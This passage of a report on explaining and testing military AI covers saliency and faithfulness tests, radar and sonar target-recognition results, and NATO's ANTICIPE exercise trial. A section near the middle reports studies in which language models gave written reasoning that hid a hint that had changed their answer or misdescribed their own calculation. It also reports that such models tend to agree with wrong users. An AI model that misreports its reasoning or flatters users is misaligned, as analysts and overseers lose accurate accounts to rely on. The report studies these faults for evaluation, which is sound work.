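| Tank and ground | 0.9 |

The tank adds 0.1 if it comes before the ground and 0.2 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The ground adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its value is 0.25, and the shadow's value is zero. These values add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The ground contributed more than the tank, which is a concern if the network will be used where the ground looks different.

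Three areas have only eight combinations, but an image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2^4096, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations or treat groups of pixels as single areas.

A program can also explain an answer by showing the *nearest training examples*. The network's last layers turn each image into a long list of numbers, and the program finds the training images with the most similar lists. If the closest ones show tanks in several places, the analyst has some reason to trust the answer. If they show a tank and two trucks in the same field, the network may be matching the field. Similarity does not prove that these examples caused the answer. Developers would have to remove them, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes, or estimate the effect mathematically. Allies may also be unwilling to show each other their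 training images.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, such that the network labels x + δ "truck"

For the tank image, the search might show that a turret echo half as strong would have changed the label. Attackers use nearly the same calculation to find adversarial examples, so an unrestricted search often returns a faint pattern that means nothing to an analyst. Developers can restrict the search to changes that could really happen, such as a turned turret, and use a radar simulator to produce the altered images. The explanation then also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

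### How to test faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used. People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them instead. If a network identifies tanks by the field around them, a faithful saliency map highlights the field, which looks wrong to an analyst. A map that highlights the turret would seem right and mislead the analyst about what the network used.

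Testers usually check whether an explanation is faithful by deleting parts of the input. They rank the pixels by the importance the explanation assigns them, black out the top 10 per cent, then the top 20 per cent and so on, and record the model's score each time. They compare these scores with those from deleting pixels in random order. If blacking out the top 10 per cent lowers the "tank" score from 0.9 to 0.3, while blacking out a random 10 per cent lowers it only to 0.8, the top-ranked pixels matter to the model's output. Testers can also start with a blank image and add the most important pixels first, which should make the score rise quickly.

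This test can be misleading because blacking out parts of a picture makes it unlike anything in the training data. The score may drop because of this distribution shift and not because the network lost the information it relied on. The problem is worse with radar images, where black already means that no echo came back, so a blacked-out area can look like a shadow.

Testers can instead fill the holes with realistic ground noise, but this may accidentally add or remove evidence. They can also train a new network on images with the same parts missing. This removes the distribution shift, but the new network may rely on different evidence from the original network, so the test measures how much information the missing parts contain.

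Two other checks do not use masks. In the first, testers replace the network's learned numbers with random ones and compute the explanation again. If a saliency map hardly changes, it probably shows only the outlines in the image, since the randomized network can no longer recognize tanks. In the second, testers train a network to take a shortcut, for instance by putting a small bright mark in the corner of every tank image. They can confirm that the network depends on the mark by adding it to images of trucks and seeing whether the network labels them as tanks. A faithful explanation must highlight the mark. This is unusually strong evidence because the testers know the right answer, but a method that finds an obvious mark may still miss a subtler shortcut, such as the texture of the soil.

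### Masking vehicles, shadows and ground in radar images

Belloni and colleagues used masks to examine what a network relied on when it classified MSTAR's vehicle images. Thales and the French and British defence ministries funded the work, which was not a NATO study. The network was trained first on ordinary photographs and then on MSTAR's training images, which the team shifted at random. It classified 98 per cent of the complete test images correctly.

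The team used existing outlines to divide each test image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and then blacked out these areas in every combination. Guessing among the ten types of vehicle would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Areas the network could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and ground | 98% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | About 33% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
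| Vehicle only | About 34% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network used the shadow least, but the averages combine very different results for individual vehicles. The most striking case is the BRDM-2, a scout car, which the network recognised 88 per cent of the time when the vehicle itself was blacked out but only 13 per cent of the time when its shadow was. The shadow hardly mattered for the T-72 tank, which the network recognised 94 per cent of the time without the shadow and never without the vehicle.

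The network also recognised 70 per cent of the BTR-70 personnel carriers from the ground alone. The team attributes this to similar ground in some of MSTAR's training and test images, which supports the suspicion that high scores on MSTAR partly reflect where the vehicles stood. The ground may also contain legitimate evidence, because pulses that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can leave echoes outside the vehicle's outline.

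Some of the results probably reflect the masks more than the vehicles. The network identified the ZIL truck 97 per cent of the time from the ground alone, but the team suspects that it may choose this truck whenever it is uncertain. It identified the D7 bulldozer 80 per cent of the time from the shadow alone, but never from the shadow and ground together. Extra information should not have that effect. An image that shows only a shadow is almost entirely black, so the network may have labelled most nearly black images as bulldozers. A list of its wrong answers would settle this. If it also labelled the shadows of tanks "D7", the 80 per cent has nothing to do with the bulldozer's shadow.

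The masks also alter the three areas unequally. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge that blacking out a shadow changes the image much less than blacking out a vehicle, and they suggest filling the masked areas with realistic ground in future tests. The experiment shows convincingly that the network's accuracy depended on more than the vehicle, but exactly how much each area contributed is uncertain.

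In a second experiment, the team rotated all the images so that the vehicles faced the same way. They then moved an 11-by-11-pixel black square across the images in five-pixel steps and recorded how often the network was still right. The most important parts were often the turret or cab and the side facing the radar, which makes physical sense because these surfaces return strong echoes. For the ZIL truck, no single part seemed to matter. A network that can use any one of several parts will still give the right answer when the square covers only one of them, so the method can miss evidence that the network uses.

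The pattern did not fully hold for another collection of images, which the team had made in a laboratory using mostly plastic model vehicles about 1.5 metres long. On those images, the network relied on the sides of the BMP-1, the centre of the T-64, and the front and rear of the T-72. An army therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another trained on different images.

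Belloni and colleagues repeated the MSTAR test with a network trained without random shifts. This network was about three percentage points less accurate, its maps were blurrier, and for some vehicles it relied more on the background. They consider the more accurate network easier to explain as well, but a blurry map can be faithful to a network that uses evidence spread over a wide area of the image. The comparison is most useful to a developer choosing between two networks with similar scores, because it can show which one relies on the background.

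### Explanations for operators and analysts

NATO's public material on explanation contains more advice than measurement. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues for the STO's IST-210 symposium, proposes interactive displays through which analysts could question and correct AI tools. The team, from six countries and NATO's communications agency, did not test the displays and lists assessment on military data as future work.

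They argue that end users want tools they can rely on, so an explanation is often "only a necessary crutch". For complex decisions with serious consequences, they still call for developers to build explanation into the system from the start, because adding it later will not repair an unreliable model.

Lavigne and colleagues also point out that developers alone cannot guarantee a system's performance, because they often do not know, and may not be allowed to know, how the armed forces will use it. The researchers would give part of this responsibility to the centres where security staff already monitor computer networks. The staff would watch for changes in the incoming data as well as for attacks, and could withdraw a model or order new training. They would need displays that show how a failing model affects the mission, whereas a developer's display can focus on the training data and the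 model's internals.

The team says AI tools for cyber defence often raise an alert that contains only the suspicious sign they detected. An administrator who has to decide whether to disconnect a computer needs to know what else was happening on the network. A forensic analyst will want different details. Even a faithful heatmap over the suspicious data would not give either of them the missing context.

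The STO's lecture series SET-336, *Artificially Intelligent Military Situational Awareness*, was held in Slovakia on 12 and 13 June 2025. According to the host, the Slovak Armed Forces Academy, Wolfgang Koch of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE directed it, and the four other lecturers included Paolo Braca of CMRE. The academy's notice lists the subject and speakers but not the content of the lectures, so it does not show what the lecturers recommended about explanation.

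Koch, Braca and two of the other lecturers have worked on target tracking, a field in which many programs are readable by design. A typical tracking program predicts where a ship should be and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K, the weight given to the measurement, is closer to 1 when the sensor is more precise. If the program predicts a distance of 10.0 kilometres, the radar measures 10.4, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.0 + 0.25 × (10.4 − 10.0) = 10.1 kilometres. An operator who asks why the track moved by 100 metres can get an exact answer. If a neural network produced the measurement, the formula shows how the program used it but not whether the network detected a real ship.

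Outside NATO, the UK-US research alliance DAIS worked on explanations for operators who watch live sensor feeds. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that these operators may find it more convenient to see explanations continuously, at least until they know the system, than to ask "Why?" after an answer, which is how people usually think of explanation. The aim is for operators to trust the system only as much as is warranted.

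Tomsett and colleagues, who belonged to the same alliance, argued in 2018 that explanation and adversarial attacks are closely connected. An adversarial example shows which small changes a model is sensitive to, and so reveals something about how it produces its output. Explanations can help developers find out why an attack worked, but a detailed explanation also shows attackers which parts of the input to change. An army may therefore want to give its analysts full explanations but withhold them from anyone who could pass them on.

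### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that explanations help soldiers much when they use AI in combat. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as part of responsible military AI, and NATO includes it in its Principles of Responsible Use. Wood thinks explainability is mainly useful for designing systems and finding faults, and that armed forces may expect too much of it on the battlefield.

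He says some weapons need no explanation because they contain little or no AI. Examples are missiles that fly towards radar transmissions and ship defences that react mainly to the speed and heading of an approaching object. Soldiers can use these weapons responsibly if they can predict when the weapons will work.

His argument about systems with opaque AI depends on the role of the human. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Explanations produced beforehand don't solve this, because nobody knows exactly which objects the weapon will encounter, from which angle or in what light. A list of every possibility would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out important cases.

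If a person supervises the system, a short explanation may omit the detail that matters, while a full one takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist's training. Wood also fears that explanations would make commanders overconfident. They might assume that soldiers trained on one system can operate another, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

Wood instead wants long practice with a particular system, like that of a handler with a military dog. He can distinguish at least six ways in which his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one that means food is nearby and Buddy hopes to reach it first. Wood could describe the signs to a stranger, but "faster than usual" is little help to someone who does not know what is usual. An animal psychologist might explain dogs' behaviour in general better than the handler, but still be worse at predicting what this dog will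 do.

Wood's military example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to a poor interface, bad communication and overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Better explanations of the system's calculations would not have addressed these causes.

The comparison with dogs is persuasive about training but has gaps. Buddy's owner soon finds out whether there was food, but the operator of a target recognition system may never learn whether a distant object was really a tank. Without that feedback, years of practice can make the operator confident but not skilled. A software update can also replace the system overnight without changing the screen, so the operator's experience may no longer apply. A soldier who has used a classifier only in summer won't know from experience how it behaves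 in snow, but if an explanation shows that it relies on the ground, a planner can anticipate the problem.

Planners, investigators and lawyers need explanations for different purposes than the operator does. A planner wants to know under what conditions the system is likely to fail, so patterns across thousands of images are more useful than a heatmap of one. An investigator who wants to know why a system labelled a bus as a missile launcher needs a faithful explanation, even if it takes a week to understand. A lawyer reviewing the resulting attack has to judge whether the people involved acted reasonably on what they knew, and test results and a record of what appeared on the operator's screen may be more useful for that than any heatmap. Lavigne and colleagues likewise expect the requirements for explanation to vary with the user's role and task.

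Wood supports explanations before and after a mission, so much of this is compatible with his position. He also assumes that states review the legality of new weapons before using them, as the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and a reviewer could use an explanation to look for dangerous shortcuts. The disagreement is about the seconds or minutes in which an operator must accept or reject an answer. Wood's argument about that period is plausible but philosophical, and only trials with users can show whether a particular explanation helps them catch more errors than it causes.

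### The reasons that language models give

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences. For example, an analyst who asks for an assessment of a border crisis might receive a conclusion with five supporting points. The model produces these points in the same way as the rest of its text, and they do not necessarily describe the calculation that led to the conclusion, even though they read like a colleague's explanation.

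Researchers can test a model's written reasoning much as they test a heatmap, by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer.

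In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a simpler mismatch between a model's explanation and its calculation. They traced how the model added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages may no longer apply. A military buyer can repeat the hint test on the model it intends to use. It could, for example, request the same intelligence assessment twice and mention in one request that the commander expects an attack from the north. If the conclusion changes to an attack from the north but the stated reasons refer only to troop movements and bridges, the reasons are not faithful.

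Lavigne and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, whereas intelligence analysts need to weigh competing hypotheses. This agreement is harder to detect when a model adopts the commander's view and gives plausible reasons for it than when it simply agrees.

A model's stated reasons count as an explanation of its output only if tests show that they match what influenced it. Without such tests, they can still be useful as arguments. If a model's output is that a bridge is closed, and it cites a report, the analyst can read the report and judge the claim without knowing how the model produced it. Reading the cited report will not reveal other reports that the model did not use, so the analyst also needs to search for evidence against the conclusion.

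## Trials with military users

A trial with users has to test the people and the software together, because even an accurate program can make a headquarters perform worse if the staff ignore its correct warnings and act on its false ones. NATO's most prominent public trial of this kind involved ANTICIPE, a tool that searches incoming reports for signs of what an opponent may do next. Military staff used it for two weeks during a large exercise in 2023. The public accounts give the trial's aims and a short verdict but no measurements, so they are only weak evidence that the tool improved decisions, though they are good evidence that it could run in a realistic headquarters.

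### Three years of delay

ANTICIPE (Augmented Near real-Time Instrument for Critical Information Processing and Evaluation) came from a joint project of the French engineering school ENSC and the company ThalesRaytheonSystems. The STO task group IST-157, which studied human considerations in the use of AI for command and control, chose ANTICIPE for an experiment.

NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020) points out that nations will introduce AI in different ways and may use their systems side by side in one operation. This makes the group's subject important to an alliance, since a common way of describing what the operator and the machine each do would help a commander plan for such an operation. Another group, HFM-330, dealt with the related question of meaningful human control.

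IST-157 planned to try ANTICIPE in 2020 at the exercise Steadfast Jupiter-Jaguar. First the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine prevented the trial, according to NATO STO's *2023 Highlights*. A successor group, IST-192, which included six nations and two NATO bodies, carried it out at Steadfast Jupiter 2023 (STJU-23).

STJU-23 was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff plan and direct an operation while computers simulate the forces. NATO C2COE (2023) describes it as NATO's largest exercise of this type that year. It trained and evaluated the headquarters of the NATO Response Force for 2024 in an Article 5 scenario, the defence of a member under attack. About 7,000 people took part in the exercise as a whole. The number who used ANTICIPE is not public and was probably far smaller.

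The exercise ran at NATO Secret level, so the tool first had to pass security accreditation. This was an achievement, because a research prototype that reads a headquarters' messages needs access to some of its most sensitive information.

### From a radio message to a warning

Before an operation, a commander lists a few questions whose answers could change an important decision. NATO calls these questions the commander's critical information requirements. Staff officers then look for the answers in incoming reports, which are too numerous to read in full.

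ANTICIPE divides each requirement into smaller parts that software can search for. *AI in support of complex decision-making* (Desclaux, 2019), a presentation by one of ANTICIPE's developers, defines a *trigger* as an act, event or situation that may cause critical information to emerge. A *cue* is a weak signal that can look like background noise until someone connects it with other information.

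The presentation uses a fictional war in which NATO has deployed to a country called Tytan. The first of the air commander's ten requirements is to know whether the neighbouring state of Kamon or armed groups acting for it are preparing a major offensive. One trigger for this requirement is the behaviour of a militia, the Elkaim, and one cue for that trigger is that the militia has portable anti-aircraft missiles.

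During the operation, a pilot receives a radio warning that someone has seen such missiles with Elkaim fighters near a town. The tool finds the cue in the message and links it to the trigger and the requirement. The commander can then restrict helicopter flights and prepare air patrols over the area before anyone fires a missile.

One component collects documents, another annotates them, and a third searches the annotated text for cues using dictionaries and ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts and the relations between them. The sources include staff documents, intelligence products, radio traffic, aircraft tracks and public news. People check the material at two points. The user can see the opponent's activity in several displays. One resembles a seismograph and plots when cues appeared and how heavily they are weighted.

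An officer who doubts a warning can, in principle, follow the chain back from the requirement to the cue and read the original message. This is easier to check than a heatmap over an image, but it helps only when the tool has produced a warning. In ThalesRaytheon's *Innovation*, the manufacturer describes ANTICIPE as extracting information "predefined as critical". If an offensive begins with a sign that nobody predefined, the tool may give no warning, and an officer may find that reassuring.

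Desclaux lists avoiding personal and organisational bias as one of the tool's benefits. That seems optimistic, because the staff's assumptions determine the requirements, triggers and cues. The tool may stop a tired officer from overlooking a report that contradicts the plan, but only if someone anticipated that such a report would matter.

The weights are another possible source of error, because several cues can come from one event. Suppose the staff put the chance of an offensive at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each of three cues is three times as likely to appear if an offensive is coming. If the cues are independent, the new odds are:

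(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75 per cent

But if the second and third cues come from a staff summary and a news story that both repeat the first report, they add no new evidence. The odds are then only 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. Desclaux gives no formula for ANTICIPE's weights, so outsiders cannot tell how well it handles repeated reports.

### What IST-192 set out to measure

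The sponsor's fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), gives the experiment's main aims as exploring how ANTICIPE affects decisions in complex situations and how it affects the way a staff develops, monitors and assesses the commander's requirements. The group researched trust, situation awareness, mental workload, and how people and the system work together. It also studied the user experience and possible effects on a headquarters' "battle rhythm", its regular cycle of meetings and reports.

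IST-192's questionnaires and scores are not public, but researchers have common ways to study each subject. They can measure trust with a questionnaire, although people who report more trust in automation do not necessarily use it more. For situation awareness, they can ask officers where the enemy's units are and compare the answers with the exercise controllers' records. To study teamwork, they can count how often users correct the system or hand a task over to it. To measure workload, they can ask users how much spare capacity they had. Low workload is welcome if the tool has taken over tedious searching, but less so if users have stopped checking its results.

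These measures also affect each other. Busy people tend to accept more of what an automated system proposes, so acceptance could rise on a hectic day of the exercise even if the tool's accuracy fell. Researchers would need to record workload and accuracy together to notice this.

A "shadow" headquarters used ANTICIPE under the supervision of IST-192. The main headquarters faced the same scenario without the tool, so staff with and without it could in principle be compared, but neither the fact sheet nor NATO STO's account mentions such a comparison. Officers from the NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence were also at the exercise, where they advised the headquarters in Brunssum and focused on its decision-making process.

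Such a comparison would also have needed care, because the two headquarters had different people and only the main one had to live with its decisions. A better design would give ANTICIPE to one of two similar shadow teams for the first week and to the other for the second, so that each team would work both with and without it.

NATO STO reports that the trial raised the tool from technology readiness level 4 to level 6. On this nine-point scale, level 4 means that a technology works in a laboratory, and level 6 means that a prototype works in a relevant environment. The scale measures technical maturity, so a tool can reach level 6 without improving decisions, or even while making them worse.

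According to the same account, the system's live performance was "not perfect". This could mean that it ran slowly, missed cues or produced too many false warnings. Better computers may be enough to fix slowness, but missed cues may require a different design.

In its review of the following year, NATO STO claims that the prototype showed how such a tool can speed up decisions. It gives no decision times, and a headquarters can also decide faster by checking less. NATO STO considers IST-192 a clear success, partly because visiting generals and admirals showed interest in it. Their interest probably helped the project continue, but senior visitors watching a demonstration cannot know how many cues the tool has missed.

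### Calibrated trust

The users' trust in ANTICIPE should match what the tool can do, so a rise in trust during the two weeks would not by itself show whether the trial went well. *Human Autonomy Teaming*, which proposes a model of trust, describes this match as calibrated trust, meaning confidence that rises towards a suitable level rather than a maximum.

For example, suppose a tool gives 100 warnings, 60 correct and 40 false. Two officers, A and B, each act on 60 of the 100 warnings.

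| | Right warnings (60) | False warnings (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer acts on the warning | Warranted reliance: A 54, B 36 | Unwarranted reliance: A 6, B 24 |
| Officer ignores the warning | Unwarranted rejection: A 6, B 24 | Warranted rejection: A 34, B 16 |

The two officers rely on the tool equally often and might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire, but A responds correctly to 88 of the 100 warnings and B to only 52. A acts on 90 per cent of the right warnings and 15 per cent of the false ones. B acts on 60 per cent of each, so B's choices don't depend on whether a warning is right.

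Suppose that B comes to like the tool and acts on 90 per cent of all warnings. B then follows 18 more right warnings than before, but also 12 more false ones. The number of warnings that B treats correctly rises from 52 to 58, but B is no better at telling right warnings from false ones. The change could still do serious harm if acting on a false warning sends aircraft away from a place that needs them.

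To fill in such a table, researchers need to know which warnings were right and count the events for which the tool gave no warning. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again*, a small study of pilots on a simulated bombing mission, contains an example. The pilots used a program that proposed flight paths. One pilot asked it for a new path, which could not help because the program did not detect the threat, a group of soldiers with rocket-propelled grenades. The study counts this as overtrust.

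The pilots followed a proposed path for 62 to 73 per cent of their flying time. The study classed 33 to 82 per cent of their behaviour as appropriate trust, as opposed to too little or too much, which is a much wider range. How much someone uses a tool is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it. All the pilots hit the target and survived, so mission outcomes did not separate good use from bad either.

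Appropriate trust tended to be higher among pilots who had used the program more often. Practice may have taught them when to rely on it, or pilots who understood it from the start may have chosen to use it more. Each pilot used it only six to thirteen times, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Trust also depends on past experience. In the model in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, a user's initial trust influences how later experience changes it, and someone who distrusts a system but has to keep working with it may regain some or all of the lost trust. A fault on the first morning of a two-week exercise could therefore affect users' answers on the last day, even if the developers repaired it within hours.

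### Why one exercise proves little

Officers in a headquarters talk to each other and share information, so testing a tool with twenty of them does not give twenty independent results. If one influential officer decides the tool is useless, the others may stop looking at it. For many questions, the whole shadow headquarters therefore counts as a single case.

Even a direct comparison between two teams would then prove little. If the tool has no effect and the teams are equally good, the team that uses it still has a 50 per cent chance of doing better. It would have to do better in five exercises out of five before luck became an unlikely explanation:

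(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

With one large exercise a year, that would take five years, and the developers would presumably have changed the software several times by then. Smaller experiments with many teams and short scenarios could produce an answer sooner, but they would lack the noise and pressure of a real headquarters.

Exercises are also partly scripted. Planners write reports and feed them to the players at set times, and they generally want the staff to notice the important ones. A real opponent tries to hide signs of its activity and may plant false ones. Scripted reports may also be clearer than hurried radio calls, which would make a text-searching tool seem more effective than it would be in war.

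But researchers can also use the script to check what there was to find. If the planners insert 40 relevant reports, and the tool finds 30 of them and raises 15 false warnings, it has found 75 per cent of the reports, and 67 per cent of its warnings are right. IST-192 could have measured ANTICIPE's accuracy this way, and a possible buyer would learn more from those two figures than from the readiness level.

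The script is much less help in judging decisions. If the commander restricts helicopter flights after the missile warning and the militia shoots down no helicopters, the restriction may have saved a crew, or it may have delayed supplies for no reason. Experienced officers could rate the decision without knowing whether the team had used the tool, but they may disagree with one another, and their ratings would reflect current doctrine as much as the tool's effect.

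### The hackathon on exercise data

Recordings could partly make up for the lack of repeat runs. Researchers could feed the same stored messages to ANTICIPE many times, changing one setting each time, and compare its older dictionaries and ontologies with a newer language model. This requires usable data from past exercises.

Such data exist, but NATO has found them hard to use. According to JALLC, the alliance's centre for joint analysis and lessons learned, exercise data are often so plentiful and varied that the information others could learn from is hard to find. In 2019, JALLC began a project to use data science to explore the data from Trident Juncture 2018, a very large live exercise.

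The NATO Communications and Information Agency later hosted a hackathon in The Hague on the classified data from the same exercise. Five teams took part, with people from four member countries and four NATO commands, and five of the agency's data scientists, according to NCI Agency's *NATO hackathon* (2022). The hackathon was almost certainly the work of SAS-IST-162, a joint activity of two STO panels, because NATO STO's *2022 Highlights Report* includes an article on that activity's lessons from a hackathon with a large exercise dataset.

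NCI Agency says the hackathon produced valuable insights for future exercises. It took place in 2021, three years after the Trident Juncture exercise, and the data were still classified. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat an analysis of the data, as they can with MSTAR's downloadable radar images, and companies cannot freely use the messages to improve their products.

If more analysts had access to the data, they would still have to decide which messages mattered, and the officers who could tell them may have moved to other posts. Labeling the scripted reports while the planners are writing them would probably take much less work.

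If the tool finds a warning in a replay that the original staff missed, even better data could not show what would have happened if they had noticed it, because a different decision would have changed the later messages. Researchers can use replays to measure how well a tool finds cues, but they need live staff to learn whether the warnings lead to better decisions.

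## Sea trials of sonar recognition at the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation

Software that looks for mines is much easier to test than a tool that supports a headquarters' decisions, because the organisers of a mine-hunting exercise know where they put the mines. CMRE, the STO's laboratory, has tested its recognition software on sonar images from coasts that were not in the training data. The software did well at four of five sites but clearly worse in the North Sea. In a later trial off Portugal, the program that picks out suspicious objects missed most of the targets, so the classifier never examined them.

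### From an echo to a possible mine

CMRE's main mine-hunting vehicle, MUSCLE, is an uncrewed underwater craft with a side-looking synthetic aperture sonar. Gerg and Williams (2018), in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its usual speed as 3.5 knots (6.5 kilometres an hour) and its imaging range as about 140 metres. The sonar works at around 300 kilohertz, a wavelength of about 5 millimetres in water.

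A mine on the seabed usually appears as a bright patch, where its surface reflects the sound, with a dark shadow behind it. On a flat seabed, if the sonar is at height H and an object of height h lies at a horizontal distance x, the length of the shadow is:

L = hx / (H − h)

If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre high and 60 metres away casts a shadow about 3.2 metres long. The shadow can be larger than the object, and its outline often reveals the object's shape.

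As in other automatic target recognition, a detection program first cuts small images of suspicious spots out of a larger scene, which here typically covers 50 by 110 metres. A convolutional network then scores each small image as a target or as *clutter*, meaning anything else, such as a rock. Gerg and Williams estimate that background normally outnumbers targets by about 1,000 to 1, and that the detector reduces this ratio to about 10 to 1.

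### How the seabed and the sonar change the images

In a sonar image, flat sand gives an even grey background on which a mine stands out. Sand ripples produce bright and dark stripes, and a mine can disappear in a dark stripe. Rocks have bright sides and shadows, as mines do, so they cause false alarms. Sea grass can scatter the sound before it reaches the mine, and in soft mud a mine may sink until it casts hardly any shadow.

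The echoes can be combined correctly only if the vehicle's path is known to within a fraction of the 5-millimetre wavelength. A strong current can push the vehicle off a straight line and blur the picture.

Even the display settings can cause a distribution shift. The strongest echoes in a scene can have more than 10,000 times the amplitude of the weakest, and a program has to compress this range before a person can see detail in both. Two programs may turn the same echo into different shades of grey. A classifier trained on images from one program may therefore do worse on the other program's images of the same mine and seabed.

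### Results from five coasts

CMRE began testing deep networks on sonar images about a decade ago. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) summarises an early study by David Williams, then at the centre, in which a ten-layer convolutional network beat an older learning method in every experiment. But it also describes a study of diver-detection sonar in which a simpler network using hand-designed features outperformed two convolutional networks and reduced false alarms by 89 per cent.

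The most informative public results come from two 2018 papers. In *Exploiting phase information in synthetic aperture sonar images for target classification*, Williams (2018) tested whether the phase of the echoes, which most recognition programs discard, contains useful information. He trained three networks using only the phase of images from eight sea experiments and tested them on images from five others. Gerg and Williams tested networks on images from the same five experiments. One of these networks used only the strength of the echoes, which is the usual input. Their training set had 2,912 images of targets and 29,280 of clutter from 2008 to 2013. Their test set had 1,627 images of targets and 23,099 of clutter from 2014 to 2017.

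Both papers measure performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area, target and clutter figures in the table come from Williams's paper, and the phase scores are from his best network overall. Gerg and Williams used a different selection of images from the same surveys, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable.

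| Test site | Area searched | Targets | Clutter | AUC, phase only | AUC, strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassola, Italy, 2014 | 38.9 km² | 375 | 77,222 | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Ostend, Belgium, 2015 | 22.6 km² | 52 | 46,832 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| Cartagena, Spain, 2015 | 55.5 km² | 357 | 43,847 | 0.944 | 0.995 |
| Hyères, France, 2016 | 43.8 km² | 71 | 23,366 | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| Patras, Greece, 2017 | 19.4 km² | 72 | 4,058 | 0.936 | 0.988 |

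Both networks did worst at Ostend, the only site in the North Sea. Williams attributes this to strong currents, in which the vehicle could rarely keep to a straight line. The images were often blurred and the shadows poorly defined. His other two networks fell even further there, to 0.778 and 0.613. One of them had the highest score of the three at Bonassola, so a developer who chose a network by that score would have picked one that did considerably worse in the North Sea.

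The strength-only network scored 0.984 across all five sites but only 0.946 at Ostend. The weaker result had little effect on the overall score because 60 per cent of the test images came from Bonassola. Gerg and Williams then gave a network additional information on how the energy in the sonar signal is spread over coarse and fine patterns. This raised the overall score only to 0.988, but the Ostend score rose to 0.981. For a navy that works in the North Sea, the improvement is therefore much larger than the change in the overall score.

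The AUC does not tell an operator how many false alarms to expect. The average number of pieces of clutter that score higher than a target is:

(1 − AUC) × number of pieces of clutter

For the phase-only network, this gives about 260 at Patras, 1,070 at Hyères and 7,300 at Ostend, although the AUC is higher at Hyères than at Patras. A few very difficult targets can raise these averages a lot, so an operator would also want to know how many false alarms per square kilometre there are when the network finds, say, 90 per cent of the targets.

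Gerg and Williams's scores may be slightly too high, because they used the test images to decide when to stop training. They stopped after 20 rounds without a new maximum in the test score. Images from a sixth coast would be a stricter test, because they would have had no influence on the network.

### Very small networks and human experts

Williams's networks are much smaller than well-known networks for photographs, which have many millions of adjustable numbers. The phase-only networks each have around 10,000, and one he described in 2023 has 2,169, which would fit into less than 9 kilobytes.

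He compared such networks with human performance in *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021). The networks matched or surpassed a human expert on sonar images from diverse environments, with a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than usual. This was important for a vehicle with limited power and few training images. But the result concerns only classification, and a mine-hunting operator also has to find suspicious objects in a large scene, use the surroundings to judge them, and decide where to search again.

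A small network is probably enough because sonar images vary less than photographs in some respects. A car's size in a photograph depends on its distance, but each pixel in these sonar images covers 1.5 centimetres at any range, so a mine of a given type always appears about the same size. Its shadow also always points away from the sonar. A small network has fewer adjustable numbers, which makes it less able to memorise individual training images.

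According to *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019), CMRE's policy was to avoid ready-made networks trained on photographs and design its own around the physics of its sonar, using the large collection of MUSCLE images. The centre's evidence for this choice is mixed. When Gerg and Williams adapted a large network trained on photographs, it scored 0.989 overall, compared with 0.984 for their small network on the same input.

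That difference of 0.005 is statistically significant in their analysis, but they acknowledge that changing only the random starting values can change a network's results significantly. They would have to train each network several times to rule this out as the cause. The debate about size has continued, and *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) returns to large deep networks. For a vehicle that has to process everything on board, a slightly less accurate network may be acceptable if it is much smaller.

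Researchers can also build knowledge of sonar into the training. *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* (2020), which used images from CMRE, describes a method intended to ignore the grainy noise in a sonar image and work out where the object is, as people do without thinking. The paper identifies high false-alarm rates and scarce training images as the main unsolved problems.

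### Testing on whole unseen sites

MUSCLE may image the same rock several times from neighbouring tracks. If developers randomly split the images into training and test sets, some images of that rock will be in each set, and the network can score well by memorizing the rock. Developers can prevent this by keeping all images from a site in the same set.

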